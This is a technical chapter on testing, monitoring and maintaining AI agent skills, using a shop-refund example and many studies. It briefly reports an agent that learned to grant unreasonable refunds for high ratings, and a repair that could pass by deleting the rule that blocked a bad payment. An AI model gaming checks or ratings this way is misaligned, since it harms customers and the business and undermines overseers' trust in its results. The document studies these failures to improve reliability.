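A suite can pass even if its tests never exercise most of a skill's instructions. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) measure this much like code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. A language model turns the skill's instructions into statements of the form "when X, the agent shall do Y", and people correct them. For a spreadsheet skill, one statement is that when the agent adds calculated values, it shall use Excel formulas.

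A second model then reads each trace. A run covers the instruction only if the agent added a calculated value, in which case the agent either followed the instruction or broke it. On 359 sampled cases, this model agreed with people about coverage 89% of the time.

Tan and colleagues extracted 4,283 statements from the 202 skills that come with the *SkillsBench* tasks. Across five combinations of model and agent software, average coverage ranged from 38.66% to 45.51%, so more than half of the instructions went untested even in a benchmark made to evaluate skills. Successful runs covered about 10 percentage points more than failed ones but still broke roughly a quarter of the instructions that applied.

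The researchers next looked at failed tasks in which the agent had broken a relevant instruction. They rewrote the skill to emphasise that instruction without adding new information, for instance by turning it into a checklist item. Agents then solved an average of 16.0% of the tasks they had failed, ranging from 7.0% for the weakest combination to 30.7% for the strongest.

Some of these recoveries are probably luck. An agent that succeeds on a task half the time will often pass on a second try with the unchanged skill, and the study didn't measure how often that happens. Tan and colleagues ran each revised skill three times, which makes the 16.0% more precise but doesn't remove this problem. They also reran only failed tasks, so the result would not show any tasks that the new emphasis broke.

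Coverage is most useful as a list of missing tests. If no test of the refund skill involves a failed payment, the skill's instruction for failed payments will show up as uncovered. But a skill that doesn't mention vouchers can reach 100% coverage without any voucher tests.

### Finding out when a model no longer needs the skill

In March 2026, Anthropic added testing features to skill-creator, its tool for writing skills. According to *Improving skill-creator*, most skill authors are experts in their own field, not engineers, so the features require no programming. The author supplies test requests, any necessary files and a description of a good result. Separate agents run the tests in parallel, each with a clean context so that one test can't influence another.

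Skill-creator's benchmark mode records the pass rate, time and token use, so a skill's author can compare results after an edit or a model update. In an example from Anthropic that ITmedia reproduces, the pass rate was 100% with a skill for PDF files and 40% without it. Skill-creator can also have an agent compare outputs from two versions of a skill, or from runs with and without it, without knowing which is which. It can suggest changes to a skill's description so that Claude loads the skill at the right times. Anthropic reports that this improved loading for five of six public skills, but doesn't say by how much.

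Anthropic distinguishes skills that help a model do something it can't yet do reliably from skills that record how a team wants its work done. The first kind can become unnecessary. If a newer model passes the tests without the skill, the same techniques may already be built into the model, and the author can consider removing the skill to save tokens and eliminate a possible source of errors.

The decision to remove a skill is reliable only if the tests cover what the skill teaches. A new model might pass twenty ordinary refund tests without the skill and still get a voucher refund wrong, because it can't infer the shop's voucher rule from general ability. The author should also check whether a cheaper model that still uses the skill needs it, and keep the tests after removing the skill in case a later model does worse.

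### What maintenance involves

*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 750,898 changes to 84,200 skills on GitHub, including only skills with more than three recorded changes. Even among these, 58.5% had fewer than five changes after their creation, and 4% had more than 20. Most of the frequently edited skills came with scripts, extra documents or other material tied to a particular project, so they had to change as the project did.

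Edits tend to come in bursts, with 83% following the previous one within a week. A full suite with many repeated runs may be too slow and expensive to run after every edit. A developer can run the tests for forbidden actions and recent failures after each edit, and the whole suite before release.

The researchers used a language model to classify the changes in 5,628 actively edited skills. About half the changes aimed to improve something that already worked, the kind of change for which a regression suite is most useful. But only 35% of skills in the full set told the agent to verify its results, and verification steps made up under 5% of the changed parts in the actively edited skills.

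Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners before and after 876 edits meant to improve security, and most of the edits did not reduce the number of serious warnings. The number fell after 15% of the edits according to one scanner and 11% according to the other, and it rose after 13% and 7%, respectively. Scanners miss some problems and raise false alarms, so these figures don't prove that the other edits failed. They do support the researchers' call for tests that run representative tasks before and after each edit.

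### Tools that pass alone and fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies an unusual kind of skill, a short block of numbers learned in training and placed in a small language model's input alongside the task. One skill might move the first digit of a number to the end, and another might swap neighbouring digits. With both skills in the same call, the models averaged at most 7.6% accuracy. When they applied the skills in two separate calls, accuracy was between 88% and 100%.

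Replacing a skill could also break a working combination. On two models, skills trained alongside particular partner skills reached median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3% with those partners. The medians fell to 12.7% and 0.5% when the partners were replaced with other versions, even though each replacement was at least 90% accurate alone. A simple repair of a failing pair, using eight examples, also damaged the edited skill, whose median accuracy on its own task was then between 1% and 23%. Including examples of the original task in the repair largely prevented this damage.

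The same study found that written skills combined better. On the largest model, 17 of 29 pairs of written skills did about as well in one call as in two, but ten pairs still interfered, including all six in which the order of the steps affected the result. The study used small models and artificial tasks, so its failure rates don't apply to current agents. But the experiments show that skills that pass separate tests can still fail when combined, and Tank and Nama's work on unopened skills suggests that written instructions can interfere in large models too.

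Pure programs can't interfere with each other through a model's input, but they can conflict through shared data. Suppose the shop adds a tool that cancels orders and returns the money. It passes its tests, and so does the refund tool. If a customer reports a broken lamp and also cancels the order, both tools may refund the lamp. A library of 30 tools has 435 pairs, too many to test thoroughly, so the developer should start with pairs that change the same records or that agents often use together.

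### Failures nobody has recorded

A regression suite can only test situations that someone has anticipated or that have already caused trouble. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two changes to its coding agent that passed the company's tests in spring 2026 but made the product worse.

The first was an instruction to keep messages short, with at most 25 words between function calls. Several weeks of tests showed no regression, and Anthropic released it on 16 April. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A suitable test existed, but Anthropic hadn't included it in the suite it ran before release.

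The second change was meant to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful. The change had passed human and automated reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle that long, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

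Anthropic's course page recommends turning every such incident into a permanent test. This prevents a repeat, but only after the first users have run into the problem. If the shop starts accepting a new payment method, the refund suite will still pass, because none of its orders uses that method.

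## Monitoring after release

The first order with a new payment method will probably reach the refund tool in real use, not in a test. The developer therefore needs to limit how much damage a fault can do before anyone notices it, and to look for faults that the tests didn't cover.

### Releasing a tool in stages

In a shadow run, the tool receives a real task but its actions have no effect. The shop's agent handles the order as before, while the refund program works on the same order with substitutes for the payment and email services. Someone then compares the two results. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a week and 2% involve a voucher, a week of shadow runs will include about 20 voucher orders. If the agent splits the money correctly, the program's refund will differ from the agent's on each of them.

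However, like a replay against recorded states, the comparison only measures agreement with the agent, so it won't show that the email goes out too early. A shadow run also can't test steps that depend on the tool's own actions. For example, a tool that checks the payment service's records for its own refund will find either no refund or the agent's.

In the next stage, the tool handles a small share of real tasks. At 5% of orders, or 50 a week, people can check every result. Two weeks without an error give 100 clean runs, enough to rule out a failure rate above about 3% on orders like these. The shop should pick the orders at random, because a test on simple orders picked by staff applies only to simple orders. Random selection also makes the agent's remaining orders a fair comparison group. A cap on the refund amount limits losses, but refunds above the cap remain untested until the shop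 raises it.

The shop can then increase the share in steps, for example to 25% and then to all orders. It should write down the conditions for each step in advance, so that a bad week is harder to explain away. These could include no double payments and no more errors than the agent makes.

The last part of the plan is rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of the tool or to the agent. The shop has to keep the old version. It also has to record which version handled each order, because a rollback stops further errors but doesn't recover money already paid. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) describes a system for workflows that mix code and written steps. The system labels each workflow provisional, released or retired. Agents no longer find a retired workflow, but the system keeps it for rollback and analysis.

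Restoring an older version helps only if an edit to the tool caused the fault. If the order system has switched to cents, the previous version will also read the amounts as euros, so the shop has to go back to the agent.

### What to watch

| Signal | What it could reveal about the refund tool | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and contract errors | The order system has renamed the "total" field | Changes that no rule covers |
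| Escalations | A sudden rise suggests a new kind of order | Orders on which the tool should have stopped but didn't |
| Unusual outputs | The average refund jumps from 40 to 4,000 euros | Faults that were there from the start, or that leave the output looking normal |
| Audited outcomes | Any error that an auditor can recognise | Rare errors, often for a long time |

The first three signals need no human labour until an alarm goes off. The system in *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (2026) marks a web tool as invalid when a precondition or postcondition fails, and the agent plans the task without it. The same paper mentions two alternatives, an expiry date and periodic retesting. These suit tools that run only a few times a year, because infrequent runs give few chances to detect a fault. According to the paper, access limits and tests that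 check whether a user is human can trigger false alarms, so one failed condition doesn't prove that the tool is broken.

*SoK* reported in February 2026 that agent systems mostly had no way to detect drift before it caused failures. It recommended tracking how each skill performs, checking for deviations from its past behaviour, and linking failures to known changes in the environment.

### How many silent errors an audit finds

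A silent error triggers none of the automatic signals. Suppose the shop runs the refund tool 1,000 times a week and starts selling goods from other merchants, who must pay for refunds on their own products, but the tool still charges these refunds to the shop. The customer gets the right amount, no rule fails, and nobody complains. If 2% of refunds involve these goods, the tool makes 20 silent errors a week.

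To find them, someone has to audit runs that look fine. If the shop audits a random 5%, or 50 runs a week, it will find one of the 20 errors on average. In some weeks it will find none. When an audit finds μ errors on average, the chance that it finds at least one is approximately

1 − e^(−μ).

With μ = 1, this is 63%, so there is more than a one-in-three chance that the first week's audit finds nothing. After three weeks μ is 3 and the chance is 95%. The table shows the effect of the error rate:

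| Silent error rate | Errors per week | Errors found per week, on average | Weeks until a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.05 | 60 |

In every row, the tool makes about 60 errors before the chance of finding at least one reaches 95%. This number depends on the share of runs that the shop audits, not on the error rate. If the shop audits 25% of runs, the number falls to about 11. A shop can therefore choose its audit share by deciding how many wrong refunds it could accept before someone finds one.

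One error in 50 audited runs is also a poor estimate of the error rate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a success or failure rate, runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%. After the first error, the shop should search for similar cases. Here, it can list every refund for another merchant's product and correct them all.

Audits of particular groups find known risks much faster than a random sample does. For example, the shop could check every refund that involves a new payment method for the first month after adding it. It still needs the random sample, because nobody can pick out a group for a problem they haven't thought of. It should estimate the overall error rate from the random sample only.

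The auditor also needs evidence from outside the tool. The tool's log shows a valid amount and a successful payment, so the auditor has to see who sold the lamp to notice the error. An error found in an audit should then become a test. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that developers often inspect traces on a separate monitoring platform and rarely turn what they check there into automated tests.

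### Ten months of watching web extractors

Programmers faced this problem in the 1990s, when they built "wrappers", small programs that extract data such as book prices from web pages. Some systems learned the extraction rules from pages on which a person had marked the right data, much as an agent now builds a tool from traces. When a site changed its layout, a wrapper might return nothing or return the wrong data without reporting an error.

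In *Wrapper Maintenance*, Lerman, Minton and Knoblock (2011) monitored 27 wrappers from May 1999 to March 2000. Every 7 to 10 days, they ran the same 15 to 30 queries through almost every wrapper and compared the output with the last output known to be correct. Their program had learned how the values in each field usually begin. A street address, for instance, starts with a number and a capitalised word. It also measured features such as the number of results per page and the density of digits. The program raised an alarm if the new output no longer fitted, according to a statistical test.

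The researchers checked all 438 comparisons by hand and found 37 changes, seven of which came from edits to the wrappers. The monitor caught 35 of the 37 and gave 13 false alarms, so about three in four alarms were real. An earlier version of the monitor gave 40 false alarms on the same data.

Most false alarms came from harmless variation. Five involved web addresses containing session codes, and five came from patterns that were too long and specific. In another case, most share prices had fallen on the day the monitor learned its patterns and risen on the day of the test. Using only the numeric features could have avoided many false alarms, but that version caught just 55% of the changes on a subset of the data.

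False alarms become a burden in a large library. The monitor raised a false alarm in about 3% of the comparisons where nothing had changed. At that rate, checking 1,000 tools weekly would produce about 30 false alarms a week.

This kind of monitor would probably detect the switch from euros to cents. It classed numbers from 10 to 1,000 as medium and larger ones as large, so a change from 40 to 4,000 would alter the pattern. But the refund program has recorded "damaged in transit" for every order since its first day, and the monitor would treat that as normal because it compares new output with old.

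### Checking what a skill depends on

A monitor can check the things a written skill's instructions rely on, even though the skill has no fixed output format to compare. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, which uses a language model to find each web address, software version and setting in a skill and decide whether the skill needs it to work. For example, an outdated version number may break the skill if it is in an installation command, but can be harmless in a comment.

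SkillGuard gave no false alarms on 599 test cases in which nothing relevant had changed. A monitor that checked every value regardless of its role gave false alarms in 40% of cases. When given a list of known changes, SkillGuard found 24% to 76% of the affected skills, depending on the model.

The researchers also ran SkillGuard on 49 real skills without such a list, using public sources such as software registries. It flagged 12 of the 22 stale skills. It also flagged two skills that the researchers had labelled up to date but later decided had drifted. An alarm from SkillGuard is therefore worth checking, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a skill still works. Public registries also don't list changes to a shop's own order system.

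### Zep Agent Skills

Monitoring can also determine how much a skill is used. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, November 2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service that writes skills from its customers' traces and adjusts each skill's standing based on the results of later runs.

The service stores a run's reported outcome separately from the evidence for it. The evidence can be absent, self-reported by the agent, or independent, meaning it comes from a tool, an authorised person or an external system such as a test suite. Only independent evidence counts as strong. The service classifies the evidence by the identity of whoever submits the report, so an agent can't label its own report as independent. A tool or external system has to register as a verifier before its reports count as independent.

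Only successes with strong evidence can support a new skill. The service counts a task and its retries as one "attempt family", so a failure followed by a successful retry counts once. Failed runs can show what to avoid, but they can't support a step in the procedure.

These rules stop an agent from vouching for itself, but they don't prevent false passes. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that the service confirms who sent a result but doesn't check whether it is true. If the shop registers a check that tests only whether the customer received the right amount, a refund for an undamaged lamp will count as a strong success.

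Two language-model roles write the skill. One proposes changes and cites the recorded events behind each claim, and the other judges whether those events support the claim. Ordinary code confirms that the cited events exist. Scanners combine fixed checks with a model to look for personal data, passwords and instructions that an attacker may have hidden in a tool's output. Before admitting the skill, the service also checks the strength of the evidence, the conditions under which the skill applies, conflicts with other skills, and any evaluations the customer requires.

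The service never runs the skill. Chalef and colleagues argue that running it would require a sandbox and access credentials for every customer's application, which they consider impractical. Customers can run their own evaluations and require skills to pass them before admission. They can also require a person's approval, but by default the service admits any skill that passes its checks.

A written version of the refund tool could probably pass the tests before release, because three successful runs support the instruction to email the customer before the payment and none contradicts it. The researchers found a related failure in one of their own skills. Two variants of a task had different rules, "liked and downloaded" and "liked or downloaded", and the compiled skill kept only one.

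An admitted skill has one of three maturity levels:

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Provisional | One attempt family supports the skill |
| Corroborated | At least two attempt families support it |
| Established | Its trust value has reached a threshold set by the operator |

The trust value is the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for the skill's success rate. It counts only uses that ended in a success or failure with strong evidence. If s of n such uses succeeded, p = s/n and z = 1.96, the trust value is

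(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If all n uses succeeded, the trust value simplifies to n / (n + 3.84). Ten successes out of ten give 10 / 13.84, or about 0.72, and 100 out of 100 give about 0.96, so a few lucky successes can't give a new skill a high trust value. One failure in the first ten uses lowers the value to 0.60.

The trust value is less suitable for detecting drift, because the formula gives old and new uses equal weight. If a skill succeeds 100 times and then fails ten times in a row because an interface changed, its trust value is still 0.84, higher than that of a new skill with ten successes out of ten. To notice such a change, a developer should also track the success rate over the last 10 or 20 uses.

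The service ranks search results with a second number, the search weight:

w = (k × f/(f + 1) + s) / (k + n).

Here f is the number of attempt families that support the skill, and k is a constant that sets how much this initial evidence counts. A skill starts with a weight of f/(f + 1), and each verified use moves the weight towards its actual success rate. A skill that keeps failing moves down the search results.

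The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt every task in three benchmarks covering bank customer service, everyday apps and office operations. The service wrote skills from the successful runs. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills, at several levels of reasoning effort. In all 26 combinations of model, effort and benchmark, success rates were higher with the skills, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

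The gains came mostly from tasks that Opus had solved. On the banking benchmark, success rose by 17.0 points on tasks that Opus had passed in all four attempts, and by 0.6 points on tasks it had never passed. On the office benchmark, each combination gained 73 to 94 tasks and lost 14 to 32.

Chalef and colleagues say that these main tests do not measure transfer to new tasks, but a smaller experiment gives some evidence of transfer. The small model Qwen3-8B solved 42.8% of simulated household tasks in new rooms without skills from its own practice runs, and 75.4% with them. When its prompt already contained a worked example of the right kind of task, the skills raised its success rate less, from 74.6% to 82.8%.

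They also state that records of use can't show that a skill caused a success. A skill could reach a trust value of 0.96 on tasks the agent would have completed without it. To measure the skill's effect, the shop could withhold it from a random share of orders, as in the small-share stage of release.

The main experiments did not test the service's monitoring. The researchers froze the skills beforehand and gave agents a fixed list instead of ranked search results. The gains therefore don't show whether the trust value or the search weight would demote a skill that had stopped working.

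### When an interface changes

How often tools break depends on what they rely on. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) argues that people overstate the risk for compiled web scripts, because major redesigns happen only once or twice a year and cosmetic changes rarely affect a script that uses stable labels in the page's code. The wrapper study found a roughly similar frequency, recording 30 changes, or about 1.3 per wrapper per year, excluding the seven edits to the wrappers. But at that rate, a company with 100 such tools would have to deal with two or three changes a week.

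The same paper argues that a script that stops in an unfamiliar situation is safer than an agent that carries on. The argument is good, but it assumes that the script does stop. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise calculates the savings from programs built from traces by assuming that the system detects every failure and passes the task to the agent. But the refund program would accept a total in cents and keep paying refunds.

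*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on programs that an agent wrote to answer questions from live websites. The system can repair programs automatically when a site's structure changes, and its coding rules forbid programs to hide errors, so that the agent sees them and can fix the program. But a program can also give a wrong answer without raising an error. One of the programs looks for tomorrow's performances in a concert hall's online calendar and, if it finds none, answers that there are none. If a redesign hid the dates from the program, the program could give the same answer the day before a concert, with no error to prompt a repair.

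Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, tested four ways of learning web skills on 355 tasks. The agents learned on one version of a website and then worked on a version with a different layout or theme. In the hardest condition, pop-up windows also blocked the page. The table gives average success rates:

| Method | Form of the skills | Original site | Changed site | Changed site with pop-ups |
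|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI | Programs | 53.7% | 41.8% | 15.8% |
| WALT | Programs | 46.8% | 41.2% | 19.1% |
| SkillWeaver | Programs | 35.1% | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Text | 50.1% | 41.3% | 16.9% |

Broken skills explain only part of these falls in success rate. On the changed site, the ASI agent called a skill about once in every ten tasks, and 14% of the calls failed. That is between one and two failed calls per 100 tasks, but its success rate fell by 12 points. The new version of the site may have been harder, and pop-ups hinder any agent. The researchers did not test an agent without skills, which would have separated these effects.

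El Hattami and colleagues found that a fallback for each step can preserve most of a workflow's value after a website changes. Every step in their system has a written procedure and may also have code. The code runs only if checks on the current state pass; otherwise, the agent follows the written procedure. They moved workflows learned on version 15.7 of GitLab, a website for software projects, to two later versions. Success was 1.7 points lower on version 16.11 and 0.6 points higher on version 18.9 than when learning afresh on those versions. Other methods that reused old experience lost 10.6 to 14.4 points.

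### Automatic repair

Many systems now try to repair broken tools automatically. The platform in the *Mano Technical Report* (2025) runs scheduled health checks on its web extractors. When one fails, a model examines the site's new structure and writes a new extractor, which must pass validation before it enters the library. The report says that this greatly reduces maintenance but gives no failure rates for the repairs.

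In the wrapper study, Lerman and colleagues' repair program used old correct output to find the same kind of data on the new pages, then learned new extraction rules from it. In tests on ten websites, it identified a field correctly 277 times and made 61 mistakes, picking the wrong text 31 times and finding nothing 30 times.

Some of the wrong text looked plausible. On a finance site, the repair program sometimes extracted the opening price or the day's high instead of the current share price. On a weather site, it extracted the day's high or low instead of the current temperature. A monitor that checks whether the output looks like a price would accept the repaired wrapper. The fault would be harder to find after the repair, because the wrapper would return a believable wrong number where it had previously returned nothing.

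For written skills, SkillGuard's repairs depend heavily on a good diagnosis. When the model was told only that a skill was out of date, 10% of its repairs succeeded. When it was also given the failed assumption and the passage that contained it, 78% did. But for simple replacements, a repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the skill and the old one was gone, which Fan and colleagues say does not prove that the skill works. In three cases where the login method had changed, every repair failed, probably because a new login method requires new steps, not just a new value.

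Repairs can also break things that worked. El Hattami and colleagues' system repaired 72.9% of later failures and had a regression rate of 4.2% after repair, compared with 15.0% to 17.0% for the other methods that kept experience between runs.

Suppose the refund tool's contract blocks a payment because the order system now gives totals in cents. An agent examines the failure and adds a line that divides the total by 100. The failed refund now goes through, and so do refunds for all other new orders. But orders from before the switch still have their totals in euros, so a customer who returns a 40-euro lamp from last month gets 40 cents. The agent could also have stopped the error by deleting the rule that blocked the payment.

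A repaired tool is therefore a new tool, and the old tool's record doesn't apply to it. It has to pass the regression suite, which should now include the order that failed and some orders from before the change. It also has to be tested on orders the repairing agent hasn't seen, then in shadow runs, and then on a small share of real tasks. The tests for a one-line repair can be quick if the developer can see exactly which orders it affects. During testing, the shop can send refunds to its general agent or to a person, as Malik's system fell back on a model after the firmware update.

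Repairs also cost money, so a tool that breaks often may not be worth keeping. Ming and colleagues tried to compile programs from traces in 20 cases, and only 11 produced a program that could repeat its three source tasks. Those programs had to run between 2 and 16 times to save as many tokens as their compilation had used, not counting the failed attempts. If a tool runs once a month and its interface changes every year, it may never save as much money as it costs.

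El Hattami and colleagues use the repair history to make this decision. In their system, a step whose code has needed too many repairs becomes a candidate for going back to its written procedure. To decide when to retire a whole workflow, the system calculates a score for each step. It divides the total tokens spent on repairing the step by the tokens used in the largest repair on record, and caps the result at 1. It then averages the scores over all steps, so that one step with many repairs isn't enough to retire a long workflow. A high average leads to a review, and the system changes its library only after the proposed change passes validation.

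## When passing the tests does not justify automation

A tool can pass every test before release, get through a staged rollout and still be a poor candidate for running unattended. The decision depends on what a failure costs as well as on how often the tool fails. Let s be the saving per run and L the average loss per failure. The added failure rate, Δp, is the tool's failure rate minus that of the agent or person who would otherwise do the job. Automation pays only if

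s > Δp × L.

Suppose a company has a tool that pays suppliers' invoices. It saves $0.50 per run, and a wrong payment costs $2,000 on average. The added failure rate must then be below 0.50 / 2,000, or 1 in 4,000. By the 3/n rule for clean records, the company needs about 12,000 independent runs without a failure to support that claim with 95% confidence. The requirement rises in proportion to the loss:

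| Average loss per failure | Highest acceptable added failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| $50 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| $2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

These figures assume that the alternative never fails. If the staff who now pay the invoices get one in 1,000 wrong, the tool can fail once in 800 runs and still break even. The company would need only 2,400 runs without a failure to support that rate, but it would have to measure the staff's error rate just as carefully.

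The 95% standard is also a choice. A company with no other evidence could instead go by its best estimate. The expected failure rate after n clean runs is then 1/(n + 2), so about 4,000 runs are enough. The stricter 95% standard makes sense if the company could not easily absorb the loss from being wrong.

It helps to write the claim down before testing. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a company that accepts a given version of its customer-support assistant for billing disputes only if the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The claim also specifies which customers it covers, how long it remains valid and which changes cancel it. About 120 conversations without a serious failure would support it, provided they resemble real use.

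The company should record different kinds of failure separately, because paying a false invoice usually costs more than refusing a valid one. Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied this problem for self-driving cars in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They found that a failure log that doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even if the analyst tries to be cautious.

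### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers reached the limits of this method long before AI agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software for uses such as aircraft, where the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They asked what an observer with no other evidence can conclude from a test of length t₀ without a failure. The probability that the software will run for a further time t without failing is

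t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a tool has run for some period without failure, the chance that it will run for an equally long period without failure is one half. After 12,000 clean payments, there is therefore about an even chance of at least one failure in the next 12,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, one would have to test for a billion hours without failure.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

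The number of bugs fixed is weak evidence of reliability. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later fixes usually improve reliability less. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time up to the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70.

Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly, and most tools that agents write are closer to this exception. If the invoice tool is a pure program and takes one second per simulated payment, 12,000 runs take less than three and a half hours. If it is a written skill, the same runs could cost $60,000 to $180,000 at the price per run that Bhardwaj gives for complex agents.

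Even for the program, someone has to decide whether each result is correct. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their argument and agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the simulation and the success check. Littlewood and Strigini also noted that they had never set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

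The runs must also be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to seriously misplaced confidence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found scenarios in which a record with no failures justifies less confidence than one with a few, probably because an unbroken run of successes can be a sign that the results are correlated.

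Correlation can also help a tester who knows which inputs tend to fail. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave three small language models many versions of the same school maths problems, with different names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when one fraction was 2/7. Their method tests failure-prone values more often, then weights each result by how common that input is in the full set. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to reach the same precision.

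However, the method has to find some failures before it can concentrate on them, and it tries only values on the tester's list.

### Other evidence and limits on damage

A tester usually starts with some knowledge. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) shows that if assessors already have fairly high confidence in a self-driving car, the distance it must still drive without failure may fall to a feasible amount. That confidence needs a basis, such as the record of similar systems.

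Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical about how much such a record can add. If all n earlier products of a method met their targets, and nothing else is known, the next one will meet its target with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If an agent has written ten payment tools and all ten proved reliable enough, there is still a one-in-12 chance that the eleventh will not be. The calculation also assumes that the new tool resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good measure of similarity for software.

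Simple design makes other kinds of evidence stronger. The company could put its payment limits in a separate module of a few lines that every payment must pass through. A person can read the whole module, and it may be possible to prove that it never releases more than the invoice amount. But a proof can contain errors, and it applies to a model of the environment. If the invoice record is wrong, the module can meet its specification and still release too much money. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

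Limiting the damage is often more practical than showing that failures are extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power under which designers could never assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so the rest of the plant had to be safe enough even if the software failed that often. For the invoice tool, a limit that reduces the average loss from $2,000 to $100 raises the acceptable added failure rate to 1 in 200, which takes only 600 clean runs to support.

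Adding a second check helps less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest. If two checkers each miss 1% of errors, they will probably both miss more than 1 in 10,000, because an error that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

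### Where more test runs do not help

Some problems remain no matter how many runs the tester adds. There is also no widely accepted measure of whether a set of agent tests is sufficient, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, so developers rely on judgement to decide when to stop.

**Irreversible actions.** If a tool deletes the only copy of a customer's records, the loss may be too large or uncertain to put into the formula. An average over many runs can hide such events. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that is catastrophic 1% of the time could still score well. The best remedy is to make the action reversible, for example by holding payments for a day or moving files to a recycle bin. The tester then also has to test the undo function.

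**The success check may be unreliable.** Suppose the check detects only a share c of all failures. After n runs with no detected failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(nc) instead of 3/n. If the check for the invoice tool misses half of all wrong payments, the limit after 12,000 such runs is 1 in 2,000, twice the rate the company can accept.

People can estimate c by checking a random sample of accepted runs against independent evidence, such as the supplier's own records. Zhao notes that agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share. If the company can't obtain independent evidence, the tool should prepare the work and leave the decision to someone who can assess it.

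People may adapt to the tool. If customers learn that the shop pays for damaged goods without looking at photos, more of them may send false claims. Last year's orders can't show how customers will behave under the new system. A gradual release gives better evidence, although customers may take months to notice the change. The shop can track damage claims per 1,000 orders and have people inspect a random sample of claims, so that customers can't predict which ones will be checked.

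Customers can also influence an agent that learns from its own work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent drew on its past cases. The agent behaved safely until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety test results suddenly got much worse. A tool written from such traces could contain the same bias, so a customer's rating is a poor check of whether the agent handled a refund correctly.

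**Inputs unlike those tested.** Zhao cites a study in which GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user can expect about 87% accuracy if 90% of their questions are like the first set, and about 59% if only 10% are. A company that knows its mix of tasks can weight its test results in the same way.

The company can't adjust for a kind of task that never appeared in the tests. The tool therefore needs a list of the cases it may handle, such as tested combinations of currency and payment method, and should escalate everything else. TraceCompiler is a good example from the building stage because it doesn't guess between adding and removing songs.

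The formula treats failures as separate events, but a program can make the same mistake on every order until someone stops it. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 refunds a week, averaging 40 euros, and the order system switches from euros to cents on a Friday evening. If the refund tool still reads the amounts as euros, it will have overpaid customers by more than a million euros by Sunday evening. A person handling the refunds would probably have questioned the first one for 4,000 euros.

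A limit on total refunds would have contained this, but years of clean runs before the switch would not have prevented it. The shop normally refunds less than 6,000 euros a day. With a daily limit of 10,000, the tool could make at most two of the 4,000-euro refunds each day. The shop still needs a rollback plan, and audits to catch errors that leave the amounts normal.

When a task depends on noticing rare exceptions, high overall accuracy does not justify automating it. Suppose one damage claim in 1,000 is false. A tool that approves every claim will be right 99.9% of the time but catch no fraud. The tester has to measure performance on false claims separately. If the tool catches all 60 false claims in a test, it probably misses no more than about 5% of similar claims. A random sample would need around 60,000 claims to include 60 false ones, so the tester should collect old cases or construct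 new ones.

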